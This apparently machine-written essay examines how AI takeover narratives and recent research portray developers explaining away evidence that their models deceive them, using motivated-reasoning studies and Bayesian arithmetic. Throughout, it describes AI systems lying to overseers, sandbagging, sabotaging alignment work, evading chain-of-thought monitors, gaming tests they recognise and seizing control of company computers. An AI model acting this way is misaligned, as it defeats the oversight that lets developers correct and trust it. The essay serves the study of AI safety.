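# How AI takeover stories show developers explaining away their models' dishonesty

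## The stories and what self-deception means in an organisation

A takeover narrative is a step-by-step story, offered as forecast, warning or fiction, in which AI systems take control of the world against human wishes. Playwrights and novelists have told such stories for a century. The recent ones come largely from people who work on AI safety, and they read more like project histories than novels, with month-by-month dates, chip counts, model names and summaries of staff meetings. In many of them, the AI's developers see signs that it is lying to them and find reasons not to act.

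The AIs in these stories descend from today's chatbots. A developer trains a large neural network to predict text, then trains it further on tasks, strengthening the internal patterns that earn high scores. Engineers don't write the model's aims directly, and no tool can reliably read them from the finished network, so the developer has to infer them from the model's behaviour and its self-reports, meaning what it says about its own aims, reasoning or past actions. A model is misaligned if its aims differ from those its developers meant to give it. A related problem is reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score by exploiting the scoring instead of doing the task, for instance by presenting an impressive plot of invented data. The usual remedy for lying is honesty training, which rewards the model for answers that graders judge honest and penalises the lies they detect.

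### Three stories

Joshua Clymer, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, published the story "How AI Takeover Might Happen in 2 Years" in February 2025. The Cognitive Revolution podcast episode *Blueprint for AI Armageddon* includes a reading of it and an interview in which Clymer puts the chance of an AI takeover at perhaps 40 percent. He calls the story his worst nightmare, not a prediction, and says he wrote it because he thinks people don't believe in a danger until they can picture it. In the story, a company catches its model, U3, faking results and tampering with the machines that compute its score. Researchers spend several months training it out of this behaviour, though some suspect they have only hidden the problem. When they question U3, it says it loves humanity, and their lie detectors find no deception. Rivals are four to seven months behind, and the company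 continues its work. By March 2026, U3 is seizing control of the company's computers, and it later controls what the safety team's experiments appear to show.

Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues (2025) wrote *AI 2027* with the stated goal of predicting the future accurately, whereas Clymer wanted to make a danger imaginable. They published it in April 2025, after about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people. The developer is OpenBrain, a fictional American company that stands in for whichever firm leads the field. Its model Agent-3 flatters users and covers up failures, though it does so less often as honesty training proceeds. The next model, Agent-4, deliberately works against the company. Safety staff collect anomalies, circulate a memo and ask to shelve the model. The leadership is interested, but the evidence is circumstantial and a Chinese rival is two months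 behind. A whistleblower leaks the memo, and a joint committee of company and government representatives hears both sides. The story then splits into a "slowdown" ending and a "race" ending.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares placed their story in the middle of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book of argument published in September 2025. According to SuperSummary's study guide to the book, a company called Galvanic leaves its new model, Sable, to work overnight on hard mathematics with 200,000 graphics chips. Within an hour, Sable has drifted into reasoning in an internal language that Galvanic's monitoring systems no longer reliably follow. Sable then repeats certain thoughts while it solves problems, so that the next round of training will strengthen them. In the morning the engineers like the results and run that training, and days later Galvanic releases the model to corporate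 customers. Yudkowsky and Soares present these details as illustration and only the ending, humanity's defeat, as a prediction. On the book's companion website, If Anyone Builds It, they say they made Galvanic fairly careful so that Sable would face a challenge. In *Why is Galvanic depicted as being insufficiently careful?* they defend the company's lapses as partly realistic and partly a way to make the story easier to write.

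### Four ways to miss a liar

All three companies carry on with a model that is deceiving them, but they do not all make the same mistake. Four things could have happened.

The first is concealment, where the evidence never reaches the developers. Galvanic is the clearest case. Its monitors look for a kind of dangerous reasoning Sable has stopped using, and Sable solves a few modest theorems but leaves the Riemann hypothesis alone because a famous proof would attract attention. Clymer's company ends up in the same position once U3 controls the experiments. One can blame such a developer for building something it could not watch, but it is harder to blame the engineers for how they weighed evidence they did not have.

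Another possibility is honest misreading, in which people weigh the evidence fairly but reach the wrong conclusion. AI research is full of oddities that mean nothing, and *AI 2027* gives the example of prompts that mysteriously work better than others. If a researcher has seen a hundred harmless anomalies and wrongly takes the next one to be harmless too, her error may be disastrous, but she has not deceived herself.

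Explaining away looks similar from outside. People received unwelcome evidence and discounted it on grounds they would have rejected had it pointed the other way. Only this is self-deception, which means holding a comfortable belief despite having evidence against it, because one wants it to be true.

The last possibility is a knowing gamble, in which developers go ahead while accepting that the danger may be real. An executive might think there is a one in five chance that the model is plotting, but continue because they believe a less careful rival would otherwise get there first. That executive may be reckless, or may even be right about the rival, but has no false belief that needs explaining.

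The distinctions matter because the remedies differ. Better detectors help against concealment but do little about people who will discount whatever the detectors find. More evidence will not stop a gambler who is already convinced by what there is. Real decisions also mix the four, since people in the same meeting can go wrong in different ways. When OpenBrain's committee meets, some researchers and executives argue that the evidence is inconclusive, and nothing in the text suggests that they are insincere. But the chief executive is hiding what he believes. He "feigns neutrality" and proposes a compromise that lets the company continue at almost full speed. A person can also slide from one state into another. Someone who accepts a one-in-five chance of catastrophe can come to believe that the chance is really one in a hundred, because that is easier to live with.

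### An unequal standard of proof

Honest misreading and explaining away end in the same false belief, so an observer cannot tell from the belief alone which one occurred. They differ in how people reach that belief. Explaining away is what psychologists call motivated reasoning, which means holding evidence to a stricter standard when its conclusion is unwelcome than when it is welcome.

The standard account of motivated reasoning comes from the psychologist Ziva Kunda's *The Case for Motivated Reasoning* (1990), which distinguishes two kinds of motive. People with an accuracy goal want the right answer and tend to use the methods they consider most appropriate. People with a directional goal want a particular answer and favour the methods most likely to produce it. They still try to build a case that would persuade a dispassionate observer, but they search their memories for facts and rules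 that support the answer they want and don't notice that the search was one-sided. A student who hopes to do well, for example, remembers past successes more readily than past failures and feels she has reviewed her record objectively. Kunda borrowed the phrase "illusion of objectivity" to describe this state.

She also argues that people can reach the conclusion they want only if they can put together a reasonable-looking justification for it, and that strong arguments often force them to accept conclusions they dislike. If she is right, developers can explain away a model's dishonesty only when the evidence is ambiguous. *AI 2027* gives its developers plenty of ambiguous evidence, since Agent-4 is caught scheming, in a sense, but there is no conclusive proof. A recording of the model announcing its plans would have been much harder to explain away.

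An experiment that Peter Ditto and David Lopez published in 1992 shows this unequal standard. Decision Science News' *Use of Differential Decision Criteria for Preferred and Nonpreferred Conclusions* quotes the psychologist Daniel Gilbert's description of it. Ditto and Lopez told their subjects they were being tested for a dangerous enzyme deficiency. Each subject put a drop of saliva on a strip and waited to see whether it turned green. Some were told that green meant they had the deficiency, others that green meant they did not. The strip was ordinary paper that never changed colour, so everyone saw the same evidence. Subjects for whom an unchanged strip meant they had the deficiency waited much longer to accept the result than those for whom it meant they were healthy.

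In a companion experiment, the same researchers had people judge a student's intelligence by turning over cards of unflattering information one at a time. Subjects could stop once they had reached a firm conclusion. Those who disliked the student stopped after a few cards, while those who liked him kept going.

These results may reflect reasonable doubt rather than wishful thinking, which is a serious objection. Someone who feels well has a reason to doubt a test strip that indicates illness, and it is sensible to check any surprising result for longer, pleasant or not. Kunda reports that critics in the 1970s made this argument against the whole field, saying that people might draw flattering conclusions because those conclusions seemed more plausible given what they already believed. The card experiment only partly answers the objection, because we may think better of the minds of people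 we like. An AI developer could make the same defence, since a team whose last three models turned out to be harmless has some grounds for expecting the fourth to be harmless too.

A little probability theory helps to separate reasonable doubt from a double standard. A warning sign is an observation more likely if the AI is deceiving its developers than if it is not, and the likelihood ratio measures how much more likely:

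likelihood ratio = P(observation, if deceiving) ÷ P(observation, if not deceiving)

Multiplying the earlier odds by this ratio gives the new odds. Suppose a lie detector goes off for 60 percent of deceptive models and 20 percent of honest ones, so that an alarm has a likelihood ratio of 3. Staff who began at odds of 1 to 9 that their model was deceiving them, a 10 percent chance, should move to 3 to 9, or 25 percent, after an alarm. Silence is also evidence, because it occurs with 40 percent of deceptive models and 80 percent of honest ones. That is a ratio of one half, so without an alarm the same staff should move to 1 to 18, or about 5 percent.

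The arithmetic allows confident staff to start from much lower odds, but they can't treat an alarm and the absence of one as unrelated. If the detector goes off as often for honest models as for deceptive ones, neither its alarms nor its silence is evidence of anything. People who dismiss the alarms as false positives and then cite a quiet month as reassurance are applying two standards to the same detector. OpenBrain comes close to doing this. In its April 2027 plan, honesty probes are among the checks made before staff are satisfied that Agent-3 is broadly aligned. By September, probes are raising alarms about Agent-4, and the less worried side replies that probes are prone to false positives. The models differ and the probes may too, so this at most suggests a double standard.

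People can have good reasons, not just motivated ones, for demanding more proof of one conclusion than of another. Airlines ask for more proof that an aircraft is safe to fly than that it should stay on the ground, because wrongly flying it could do far more harm than wrongly grounding it. An unequal standard becomes suspicious when it favours the conclusion people want, even though wrongly accepting that conclusion would do more harm than wrongly rejecting it. In *AI 2027*, the general attitude at OpenBrain is that "the burden of proof is therefore on any naysayers to justify their naysaying." The company trusts its models by default, even though trusting an untrustworthy model is the more harmful mistake.

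Kunda's review describes experiments by Philip Tetlock in which people who expected to justify their judgments to others showed less bias, but only if they learned of this before they saw the evidence. Telling them afterwards, just before they gave their verdict, made no difference. By analogy, a company gains more from writing down, before it runs a test, which result would make it stop than from calling for rigour once it has the result. Wanting to be accurate does not always reduce bias either. Kunda cites studies in which it had no effect, and one in which it made people more likely to let irrelevant information sway them.

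### How a group deceives itself

Kunda, Ditto and Lopez studied individuals. An organisation has no mind to hold beliefs, but its managers rely on working assumptions when they approve budgets, release products and reassure officials. An organisation can be said to deceive itself when its members have evidence against such an assumption, but the organisation keeps it because the alternative is unwelcome. This can happen even if no member consciously lies.

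A tester might find that a model behaves better when it seems to recognise a test. She writes that this is probably noise, but that there is a one-in-three chance of something worse. Her team leader, who is condensing ten such notes, writes only "probably noise". The next summary up the chain lists no confirmed problems, and the executive who reads it tells the board that testing found none. Each person shortens the previous message in a defensible way, but the board never hears about the one-in-three chance of something worse.

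Shortening alone would lose good news as easily as bad, so the tester's company may have misread its evidence honestly. Motive comes in when a company treats good and bad news differently. Suppose that managers forward every pass at once but ask for a rerun of every failure, up to three runs in all, and accept a pass whenever one comes. With the detector described above, a single run catches a deceptive model 60 percent of the time. If the runs are independent, the rerun rule catches it only when all three raise the alarm, or about 22 percent of the time (0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6). Nobody has falsified a result, and a conscientious manager would ask for a second look at a surprising failure. But the procedure gives unwelcome results more scrutiny than welcome ones, as the person with the saliva strip did.

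Personnel decisions can have the same effect. In May 2027 of *AI 2027*, OpenBrain's contract with the Department of Defense requires security clearances, and in the process some AI safety sympathisers are sidelined or lose their jobs, for fear that they might become whistleblowers. The average employee is then more confident in the models, though nobody has changed their mind. Defaults matter too. If training continues unless a meeting decides to stop it, an inconclusive meeting amounts to a decision to continue, and nobody has had to say that the model is safe.

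An organisation's standards can shift over time. Diane Vaughan, a sociologist who studied the decision to launch the space shuttle Challenger, coined the term "normalization of deviance" for the way a group comes to accept repeated departures from its own standards. Developers who would have stopped work over an anomaly in January might, by June, regard it as normal behaviour for their models.

What looks like self-deception in an organisation is sometimes just bureaucracy. The test is whether welcome news would have been treated the same way. If a surprisingly good result would also have waited for two reruns, or lost its qualifications on the way to the board, that suggests bureaucracy. A novelist can settle the question by reporting what the characters privately thought. When real AI companies have missed warnings about their own models, outsiders have to rely on memos, test records and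 the dates on which people learned things, and this evidence often fits more than one of the four explanations.

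## Training lies away and concluding that the model is honest

OpenBrain's staff are most reassured about Agent-3 because they catch it lying less often after training it not to lie. People can easily conclude from such a decline that the model has become honest, without noticing that they have made an inference. Writers have built takeover stories around some version of this inference since at least 2014.

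### What a penalty for lying teaches

Honesty training can penalise only the lies that graders notice, and lies of that kind become rarer. When a grader misses a lie, the lie gets the same score as a true report of success, so training strengthens whatever produced it.

Suppose a convincing report of success earns 10 points, an honest admission of failure earns 2, and a lie that the grader catches loses 10. If graders catch a fraction d of lies, a model that has failed its task can expect 10 × (1 − d) − 10 × d points from lying, which is more than it would get for admitting failure whenever d is below 40 percent. A penalty ten times larger lowers that threshold to about 7 percent but does not remove it. The same training therefore rewards honesty on tasks that graders can check well and lying on tasks that they can't.

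The falling number has a related weakness, because it is the product of two quantities:

detected lies = lies told × share of lies caught

If a model lies in 40 percent of its reports and graders catch half of those lies, they will detect lies in 20 percent of reports. If graders later detect lies in 2 percent of reports, the model may now be lying in 4 percent of them, with graders still catching half. It may also be lying as often as before, with graders catching one lie in twenty.

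In the April 2027 chapter of *AI 2027*, Agent-3 is better than earlier models at white lies and cover-ups. Like some human scientists, it also p-hacks, analysing the same data in many ways and reporting whichever result looks exciting. Before honesty training begins, it sometimes invents data. As these incidents become rarer, *AI 2027* says that Agent-3 has either become more honest or got better at lying.

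Other details in the chapter give some support to the worse reading. People need several days to check what Agent-3 does in one, so OpenBrain uses its predecessor, Agent-2, to help supervise it. This keeps the human workload manageable, but it means a weaker model is helping to supervise a stronger one. After months of testing, Agent-3 passes the honesty tests on well-defined machine-learning tasks, where researchers can easily tell honest answers from dishonest ones. On more philosophical questions, it still tells people what they want to hear. This is roughly the pattern we would expect from the points example.

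More than a year earlier, OpenBrain's alignment team had already wondered whether Agent-1 had learned to be honest only about things the evaluation could check. Staff still patch bad behaviour when they see it, though they cannot tell whether they have fixed the cause or "just played whack-a-mole". After the committee's vote, they make similar quick fixes to Agent-4.

Clymer's story, which Cognitive Revolution carries in full, shows the reader that training hasn't made U3 honest. After researchers "iron out" its faked results and score tampering, the narrator compares U3 to a child who behaves in front of its parents but might raid the candy jar when they turn away. By then U3 reasons in strings of numbers that its developers mostly can't read. It still has thoughts that break the company's written principles, but it keeps them to itself because training would correct them if it revealed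 them.

Readers can see U3's thoughts and the engineers can't, so the engineers' relief looks more foolish to readers than it would have looked at the time. Anyone who had spent months removing a fault and then stopped finding it would feel that the work had gone well.

### The treacherous turn and the training game

*Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*, an excerpt from the philosopher's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, tells an earlier version of this story in which nobody catches a lie. Driverless trucks crash and military drones kill civilians. Investigators blame the machines' poor judgment, so engineers build smarter ones. Accidents become rarer, and people conclude from this real data that "The smarter the AI, the safer it is". A research group then tests a far more general system in a sandbox, an enclosed computing environment. The system cooperates, and does so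 more as it becomes more intelligent. After some further adjustments, the results are as good as they could be. When the researchers let the system out, it turns against them.

Bostrom called this the treacherous turn. An AI cooperates while it is weak, then acts on its own aims without warning once it is strong enough to succeed. The lesson that smarter machines are safer was correct for every machine it was drawn from, because better judgment prevents the accidents that poor judgment causes. The mistake is applying it to a system that may be behaving well because its developers could still switch it off. Bostrom also describes an AI that malfunctions on purpose so that the engineers who examine the failure think they have learned something and trust its successor more. If that is possible, finding and fixing a fault doesn't guarantee progress either.

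Besides the test results, Bostrom lists pressures on his researchers as reasons why a remaining doubter would get no hearing. Critics have predicted disaster before and been wrong, large industries have money at stake, and people who have worked towards general AI for decades are not going to stop when it is nearly in reach. He doesn't say how much of the researchers' confidence comes from these pressures and how much from the test results.

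In *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI likely leads to AI takeover* (2022), by the AI safety researcher Ajeya Cotra, a company called Magma trains a model called Alex on a wide range of tasks, scoring it largely by human judgment. When researchers notice Alex deceiving someone, they work out which change to the training data or the scoring would discourage it, retrain the model, and then test it with new opportunities to misbehave. Cotra expects this to work in the sense that Magma's researchers eventually cannot devise a test in which Alex lies.

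Magma is more careful than a company that reuses its training examples, because its fresh test questions rule out that Alex has memorised particular answers. But Alex may still have learned, in general, what its testers are looking for and how to supply it, which Cotra calls playing the training game. If Magma hires more thoughtful graders, Alex has an incentive to find out what persuades them. If Magma builds artificial situations to tempt Alex, Alex has an incentive to estimate how likely each temptation is to be artificial. If Magma caught Alex doing something flagrant, such as breaking through the company's security, a heavy penalty would teach it to avoid any act that people might discover in time to punish, and so to be patient.

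Cotra argues that as long as training contains even a few situations in which a clever lie scores better than the truth, a model that tells such lies will outscore an honest one. If Magma somehow removed every such situation, the two would only tie. She acknowledges that some researchers expect training to favour honesty anyway, because doing what people intended may be a simpler or more natural strategy for a network to learn. She finds their arguments unpersuasive, but the possibility is serious and important.

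Cotra also acknowledged that the setup was artificial. She wanted to see what would follow if Magma raced ahead with only basic precautions, so she assumed that it would, and she did not claim that companies would behave this way. She thought the debate about safety might go on for years, with worried and unworried researchers drawing opposite conclusions from the same observations, because a model that has become safe and a model that anticipates its tests would both show less and less bad behaviour.

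### Three explanations for one result

A drop in detected lying can be strong evidence that training changed a model without showing whether the model learned honesty or concealment. Suppose staff begin by thinking it equally likely that the model learned honesty, that it learned concealment, and that training changed nothing. They then find that detected lying has fallen from 20 percent to 2 percent. The probability of a fall that large is 0.9 if the model learned either honesty or concealment, but only 0.01 if nothing changed, because the fall would then have to be a fluke.

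| Explanation | Belief before | Probability of the fall | Belief after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned honesty | 33.3% | 0.9 | 49.7% |
| Learned concealment | 33.3% | 0.9 | 49.7% |
| No change | 33.3% | 0.01 | 0.6% |

The last column is each starting belief multiplied by the probability beside it, then divided by the sum of all three products. For honesty this comes to 0.9 ÷ 1.81, or just under half. The staff can stop worrying that the training did nothing, but their belief in concealment has risen by exactly as much as their belief in honesty.

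Repeating the test doesn't help staff tell honesty from concealment. Each new clean result multiplies the weights of both by 0.9, so they stay equally likely. As the probability of "no change" shrinks towards zero, belief in honesty rises towards 50 percent but never passes it. If staff had instead begun by thinking honesty three times as likely as concealment, they would still think so after a thousand tests, and their confidence would rest on whatever made them favour honesty in the first place.

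Suppose the staff leave out the possibility of concealment and ask only whether the training worked. Honesty and "no change" start at 50 percent each, and the same result raises the probability of honesty to 0.9 ÷ 0.91, or about 99 percent. Their arithmetic is correct and they have falsified nothing, and they would probably say they had tested the model and followed the data.

Whether the developers have deceived themselves depends on why they didn't consider that the model might be concealing its dishonesty. A team that never thought of this has made an honest mistake in reading its evidence. It is harder to say this of OpenBrain or Clymer's company, where people have raised the possibility and the work carries on as if they hadn't. Dropping an explanation because nobody can test for it may be ordinary impatience, but it becomes motivated reasoning if the same people would have insisted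 on considering every alternative had the result been bad.

The evidence is weaker still because of how developers decide when to stop training. Magma's researchers retrain Alex until it passes their tests. Under that rule, a model will almost certainly pass in the end if it can learn either to be honest or to hide its lies, so the researchers find out only how long it took. A pass means more if they set aside some tests in advance and never train against them.

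Better evidence has to come from a situation in which an honest model and a concealing one would act differently. For example, staff might set a task where lying looks safe to the model but they have another way to learn the truth. If an honest model would pass such a test 95 percent of the time and a concealing one only 40 percent, a single pass would raise confidence that the model is honest from about 50 percent to about 70 percent, and three independent passes would raise it to about 93 percent. However, the test works only if the model believes the situation is real.

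### Real models that recognise the test

OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for deception, ran a real version of Magma's programme in 2025. They used deliberative alignment, which trains a model to reason about written rules before it acts, to reduce scheming, the covert pursuit of aims that the developers didn't intend. The Decoder's *Study cautions that monitoring chains of thought* reports that deceptive behaviour in models such as o3 and o4-mini fell from around 13 percent to 0.4 percent. Before acting, these models write out their reasoning in a chain of thought, where they often wrote that they were being tested. The researchers also established that this awareness itself helped lower scheming rates.

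A thirtyfold fall is larger than the one in the invented example, and it rules out "no change" even more firmly. The causal finding shows that some, though not necessarily all, of the good behaviour depended on the model's belief about its situation. The two headline percentages don't show how much of the improvement would remain in a setting that the model took for ordinary work.

In a March 2026 follow-up on OpenAI's alignment research blog, *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, Bronson Schoen and Jenny Nitishinskaya looked at where the awareness came from. They studied an earlier stage of o3's training, in which the company was improving the model's abilities and had not yet begun safety training. During this stage, the share of alignment-test samples in which the model remarked on being in such a test rose from 2 percent to 20.6 percent, although the training included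 no alignment tests. They use the term metagaming for the broader habit of reasoning about how someone might score or oversee a situation. In one test, the model gives private answers to a survey about its wish for more powers and must then send a copy to a safety board. In its reasoning, it considered whether a hidden check would compare the two sets of answers.

One test pushes o3 hard towards a goal and then gives it a reason to falsify a log. Between the end of the ability training and the released version, misaligned actions on this test fell from 95.2 percent to 0.7 percent, and visible metagaming fell from 54.9 percent to 2.7 percent. Schoen and Nitishinskaya write that the model may have learned to act well for the right reasons or may have learned to leave its metagaming out of the written reasoning. They are still working on ways to tell which, and they do not conclude from the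 lower figures that the model is honest.

Other results in the same post fit Cotra's story less well. In a test where a high score on a quiz would have unwelcome consequences for the model, metagaming rose from 23.5 to 54.5 percent of samples between those two stages, and misaligned actions rose from 1.7 to 10.8 percent. A model with Alex's skill at appearing safe would not have got visibly worse. During the ability training, o3 also often reasoned about oversight and misbehaved anyway. It noticed tests but did not consistently try to pass them. Schoen and Nitishinskaya are more concerned about the effects of repeated correction. When a company catches misbehaviour in a released model, it turns the case into a new test and trains for a better score, which could favour models that can tell when they are being watched.

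Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues at Apollo and OpenAI later examined whether the same thing is happening more widely, in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (July 2026). Visible misbehaviour in leading models was falling, and they wanted to know whether the models were becoming aligned or getting better at doing whatever they believed their grader would reward. According to the summary on Apollo Research's *Scheming research* page, they found that the training that companies use on real products increases reward-seeking. This makes concealment more plausible, though a model can seek reward without plotting anything.

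Experiments on specially built models show that training can leave a double standard in place. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) recounts a 2024 study in which Evan Hubinger and colleagues gave models a hidden deceptive behaviour, and one standard method for removing it taught them to hide it better. In *Training Natural Schemers*, Mitrani Hadida, Jaworski and colleagues (2026) gave a model the same score for always following a company rule as for following it only when watched. During training, the gap between its watched and unwatched compliance grew from 1–18 percentage points to 43–95. They had first given the model traits that made such a gap likely. A control model without those traits mostly did not develop the gap, so equal scores allow concealment but do not cause it on their own.

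More hopefully, *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) reports that training towards honesty significantly reduced how often models lied when they had an incentive to. Training on examples graded for deception made the models' lies more successful, without clearly changing how many they told. An audit that only counted lies would have missed this change. The experiment suggests that the frequency and success of lies can change separately, but it covered only a few openly available models, so it is weaker evidence that they usually do.

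### Aircraft and demons

The economics blogger Nicholas Decker, in *AI Alignment is the Default*, defends the practice that these stories treat as a trap. He was answering AI 2040, a plan under which the world would pause AI development at a high level of ability and use the AIs to study alignment before continuing. Decker doubts that anyone can find a deep theory of alignment in advance. Nobody has a grand theory of why aircraft crash, he argues, yet flying became safe because engineers dealt with one cause at a time. When metal fatigue in an engine brought an aircraft down, regulators required inspections for it. The industry could also act before crashes happened, by testing, building in redundancy and watching for deviations. He expects that if someone invents flying saucers, engineers will make them safe in the same way.

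He goes further and says we should expect alignment by default. Developers already train models to do what people want, and he sees no fundamental difference between an instruction to write code and an instruction not to kill everyone. He also expects AIs to be good at policing other AIs. If a dictatorship can last, he suggests, so could one with access to its citizens' inner motives.

Scott Alexander, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, replied in 2026 on his blog Astral Codex Ten with a parable. Decker falls into Hell, where demons put him to clerical work. They are strong but extremely slow, and most are less intelligent than he is. They beat him for mistakes, and harder for trying to escape, so he learns to flatter them, hand in passable work and stay put. Then he overhears that they plan to make a million copies of him, and of a dozen of his friends, and to give the copies superhuman strength.

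Decker asks several demons how they will control the copies. One points out that Decker hasn't tried to escape for months, so beating evidently works, and they will handle any new problems the same way. A duke refuses to theorise about strong slaves before there are any to experiment on. An old scholar trusts insurance to solve the problem, because traders who trained their slaves badly would pay higher premiums. Decker then asks whether the copies might obey while they are weak and revolt once they are strong. The scholar clubs him for thinking it and declares that he has now trained Decker not to want to revolt.

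Alexander anticipates the reply that he is treating software as a person. He cites the July 2026 incident in which AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the company Hugging Face to cheat on a benchmark, and suggests that aircraft don't behave this way. He also argues that punishment can teach the wrong lesson. A child punished for stealing cookies may come to accept the rule, become afraid of cookies, or learn not to get caught. Developers don't know in detail which of these their training resembles. He expects models to learn not to get caught when developers reward success on tasks that can be impossible to do honestly and penalise only the cheating they detect.

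Decker is right about a large class of faults. Metal fatigue does not depend on whether an inspector is looking, so a clean inspection is good evidence that an engine is sound. Many faults in AI models are similar. Cotra herself expects ordinary find-and-fix work to remove most everyday problems, including prejudiced speech and agents that carelessly delete a company's code. For these problems, a falling count of failures is good evidence that the model is improving.

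The comparison with aircraft fails when a fault can respond to the inspection, which can happen even in a machine with no wish for freedom. Volkswagen sold diesel cars whose software detected emissions tests and cut pollution during them. Regulators could have kept repeating the laboratory test without learning how much the cars polluted on the road. People installed that software on purpose, but the worry about AI is that training could produce something similar without anyone intending it. The o3 results make that worry reasonable because they show that a model's behaviour changed with whether it believed it was being tested.

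Alexander's parable soundly criticises the demons' evidence, since a contented slave and a patient one could both go months without trying to escape. But the reader knows from the start that Decker wants to leave, so the parable rules out learned honesty in advance. Beating a man doesn't remove his desire to go home, whereas training changes the network that produces the behaviour and might change its aims too. Alexander allows for this, saying that ethics which outlast reward and punishment are possible but hard to instil, and he places AI somewhere between aircraft and people. He also concedes in a footnote that, according to a small but growing body of research, misbehaviour learned on flawed tasks doesn't immediately spread to very different settings, which he calls great news.

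The parable therefore gives reason to doubt that patching has worked, but it doesn't show that patching has failed. The two men's remaining disagreement is mostly about their starting assumptions. A commenter on Decker's post observed that Decker assumes present models are aligned and expects later ones to resemble them, while his opponents assume present models are not aligned and reason the same way.

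Decker's suggestion about access to inner motives is the most promising part of his case, because a monitor that could read what a model is aiming for would distinguish an honest model from one hiding its aims. No one in *AI 2027*'s April chapter or in Clymer's story has a reliable monitor of this kind, and a developer can ruin one by training against it. Schoen and Nitishinskaya warn that training a model against its written reasoning, or against probes that look for deception inside the network, may teach it to evade detection. They are using models' metagaming to check new detection methods while models still write it down legibly.

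## Explaining warning signs one at a time

Training against detected lies can make a model look honest without removing every trace of deception. In the September 2027 section of *AI 2027*, OpenBrain's staff find several such traces in Agent-4. No single trace proves anything, so it matters a lot whether people consider them separately or together.

By then OpenBrain is running 300,000 copies of Agent-4, each better at AI research than any human and thinking about 50 times as fast. Its employees can barely follow the work. Agent-3 supervises Agent-4 but can't understand the internal language Agent-4 reasons in. OpenBrain wants Agent-4 to design a successor that follows the company's written principles. Agent-4 plans to make the successor loyal to Agent-4 instead, and it secretly sabotages some of its alignment research.

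When Agent-3 adds random noise to copies of Agent-4, they do better on some alignment tasks. Noise should usually make a system worse if it is trying its best. But a model that is sandbagging, or underperforming on purpose, has to use some of its ability to fail convincingly, and noise can disrupt that effort. Several probes of Agent-4's internal activity also suggest that its copies often think about deception and AI takeover, sometimes while working on something unrelated.

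Each anomaly has an innocent explanation. Agent-4's research includes preventing deception and takeover, so it has to think about both, and some of those thoughts might spill over into its other work. As for the noise, researchers are used to small changes that improve results for no reason anyone understands.

The human alignment researchers circulate a memo arguing that the company should worry because the anomalies, taken together, suggest that Agent-4 is working against it. They want to set Agent-4 aside while they run more tests, and to have Agent-3 design a more transparent system, even if it is less capable. When they later brief the oversight committee, they say that Agent-4 may be misaligned, though they don't claim to have proved that it is plotting. They also say that the whole project depends on Agent-4 and that years of progress are happening in weeks.

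OpenBrain's leaders are interested, but they regard the evidence as circumstantial. It is, since nobody has caught Agent-4 in the act and its aims have to be inferred. But circumstantial evidence can be strong. Fingerprints are circumstantial, and juries convict on them. OpenBrain could hardly have obtained any other kind of evidence, because its staff cannot read a model's aims directly.

In April, while training Agent-3, the company had already put the burden of proof on "naysayers", on the grounds that a team was looking into the concerns and its methods seemed to work well enough in practice. Its researchers couldn't then agree whether their models were following instructions, seeking reward or doing something else, and they had no way to check, so whichever side had to prove its case would lose.

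### What four weak signs add up to

The odds arithmetic from the enzyme-test discussion shows how much the leaders may be missing. Suppose staff start out believing there is a 10 percent chance that the model is deceiving them, which is odds of 1 to 9. They then see four independent warning signs, each with a likelihood ratio of 3, so each sign multiplies the odds by 3. These numbers are invented, but a reasonable person could dismiss a sign of that strength.

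| Independent signs | Odds of deception | Belief |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 to 9 | 10% |
| One | 3 to 9 | 25% |
| Two | 9 to 9 | 50% |
| Three | 27 to 9 | 75% |
| Four | 81 to 9 | 90% |

Warning signs are independent here if, once we know whether the model is deceptive, seeing one doesn't change the chance of seeing another. Agent-4's probes might not be independent. If engineers built two of them from the same examples, both could make the same mistake, so the second alarm would add little evidence to the first. If the four signs amount to only two independent ones, the staff should put the chance of deception at 50 percent, which is still alarming because Agent-4 handles the company's cybersecurity.

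Someone who treats every sign as noise gives each a likelihood ratio of 1, and after four warnings still puts the chance of deception at 10 percent. A company can end up with nearly the same estimate even if it judges each sign correctly. Suppose four teams each report one anomaly to a manager, who investigates it properly, concludes that there is a 25 percent chance of deception, and closes the file. When the next report comes in, the manager starts again from 10 percent. If the company's policy is to stop work at 50 percent, it will never stop, however many such reports arrive. Handling incidents separately is enough to cause this, even if nobody at the company wants good news.

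Four excuses can also each be believable alone but very hard to believe together. If an honest model sets off each alarm 20 percent of the time, one false alarm is unremarkable. But if the four tests are independent, it would set off all four alarms only about once in 625 tries (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2). A deceptive model that sets off each alarm 60 percent of the time would set off all four in about 13 percent of tries. A manager who accepts all four excuses one at a time is accepting a coincidence that would have seemed absurd if the excuses had been considered together.

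### When a sign really is noise

Developers are right to dismiss a sign that an honest model would produce about as often as a deceptive one. Any model that does alignment research will think about deception while doing it, so those thoughts are little evidence that the model is deceptive. But this doesn't explain takeover thoughts during unrelated work, or the noise result.

The total number of tests matters too. Suppose OpenBrain's staff had run ten independent checks instead of four and put only the four alarms in the memo. An honest model would have set off about two of the ten by chance. Each check that raised no alarm has a likelihood ratio of one half, so the full set of results multiplies the odds by 3⁴ × (½)⁶, or about 1.3. Belief in deception rises from 10 percent to only 12 percent. *AI 2027* mentions "various" probes that raised red flags but doesn't say how many didn't. It would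 have been part of an executive's job to ask for that number, and part of a safety researcher's job to include it in the memo without being asked.

An innocent explanation, such as "false positive", is also only a guess until someone checks it. If a probe goes off for no good reason, it should go off for older models that everybody trusts, and an engineer could test that in an afternoon.

### Burned seals

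Novelists can arrange evidence to suit the story, so it is useful to compare their accounts with NASA's two space shuttle disasters, where investigators reconstructed what real managers knew and when they learned it. The managers had an easier problem than OpenBrain's, since a model can deceive the people checking it and a rubber seal can't.

Each shuttle took off with two solid-fuel boosters built by the contractor Morton Thiokol. Crews assembled them from steel segments and sealed each joint with two rubber O-rings, the second as a backup. The Rogers Commission's *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident* (1986) traces how the seals deteriorated. Neither NASA nor Thiokol had expected hot gas to reach the rings.

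| When | What engineers found | What managers did |
|---|---|---|
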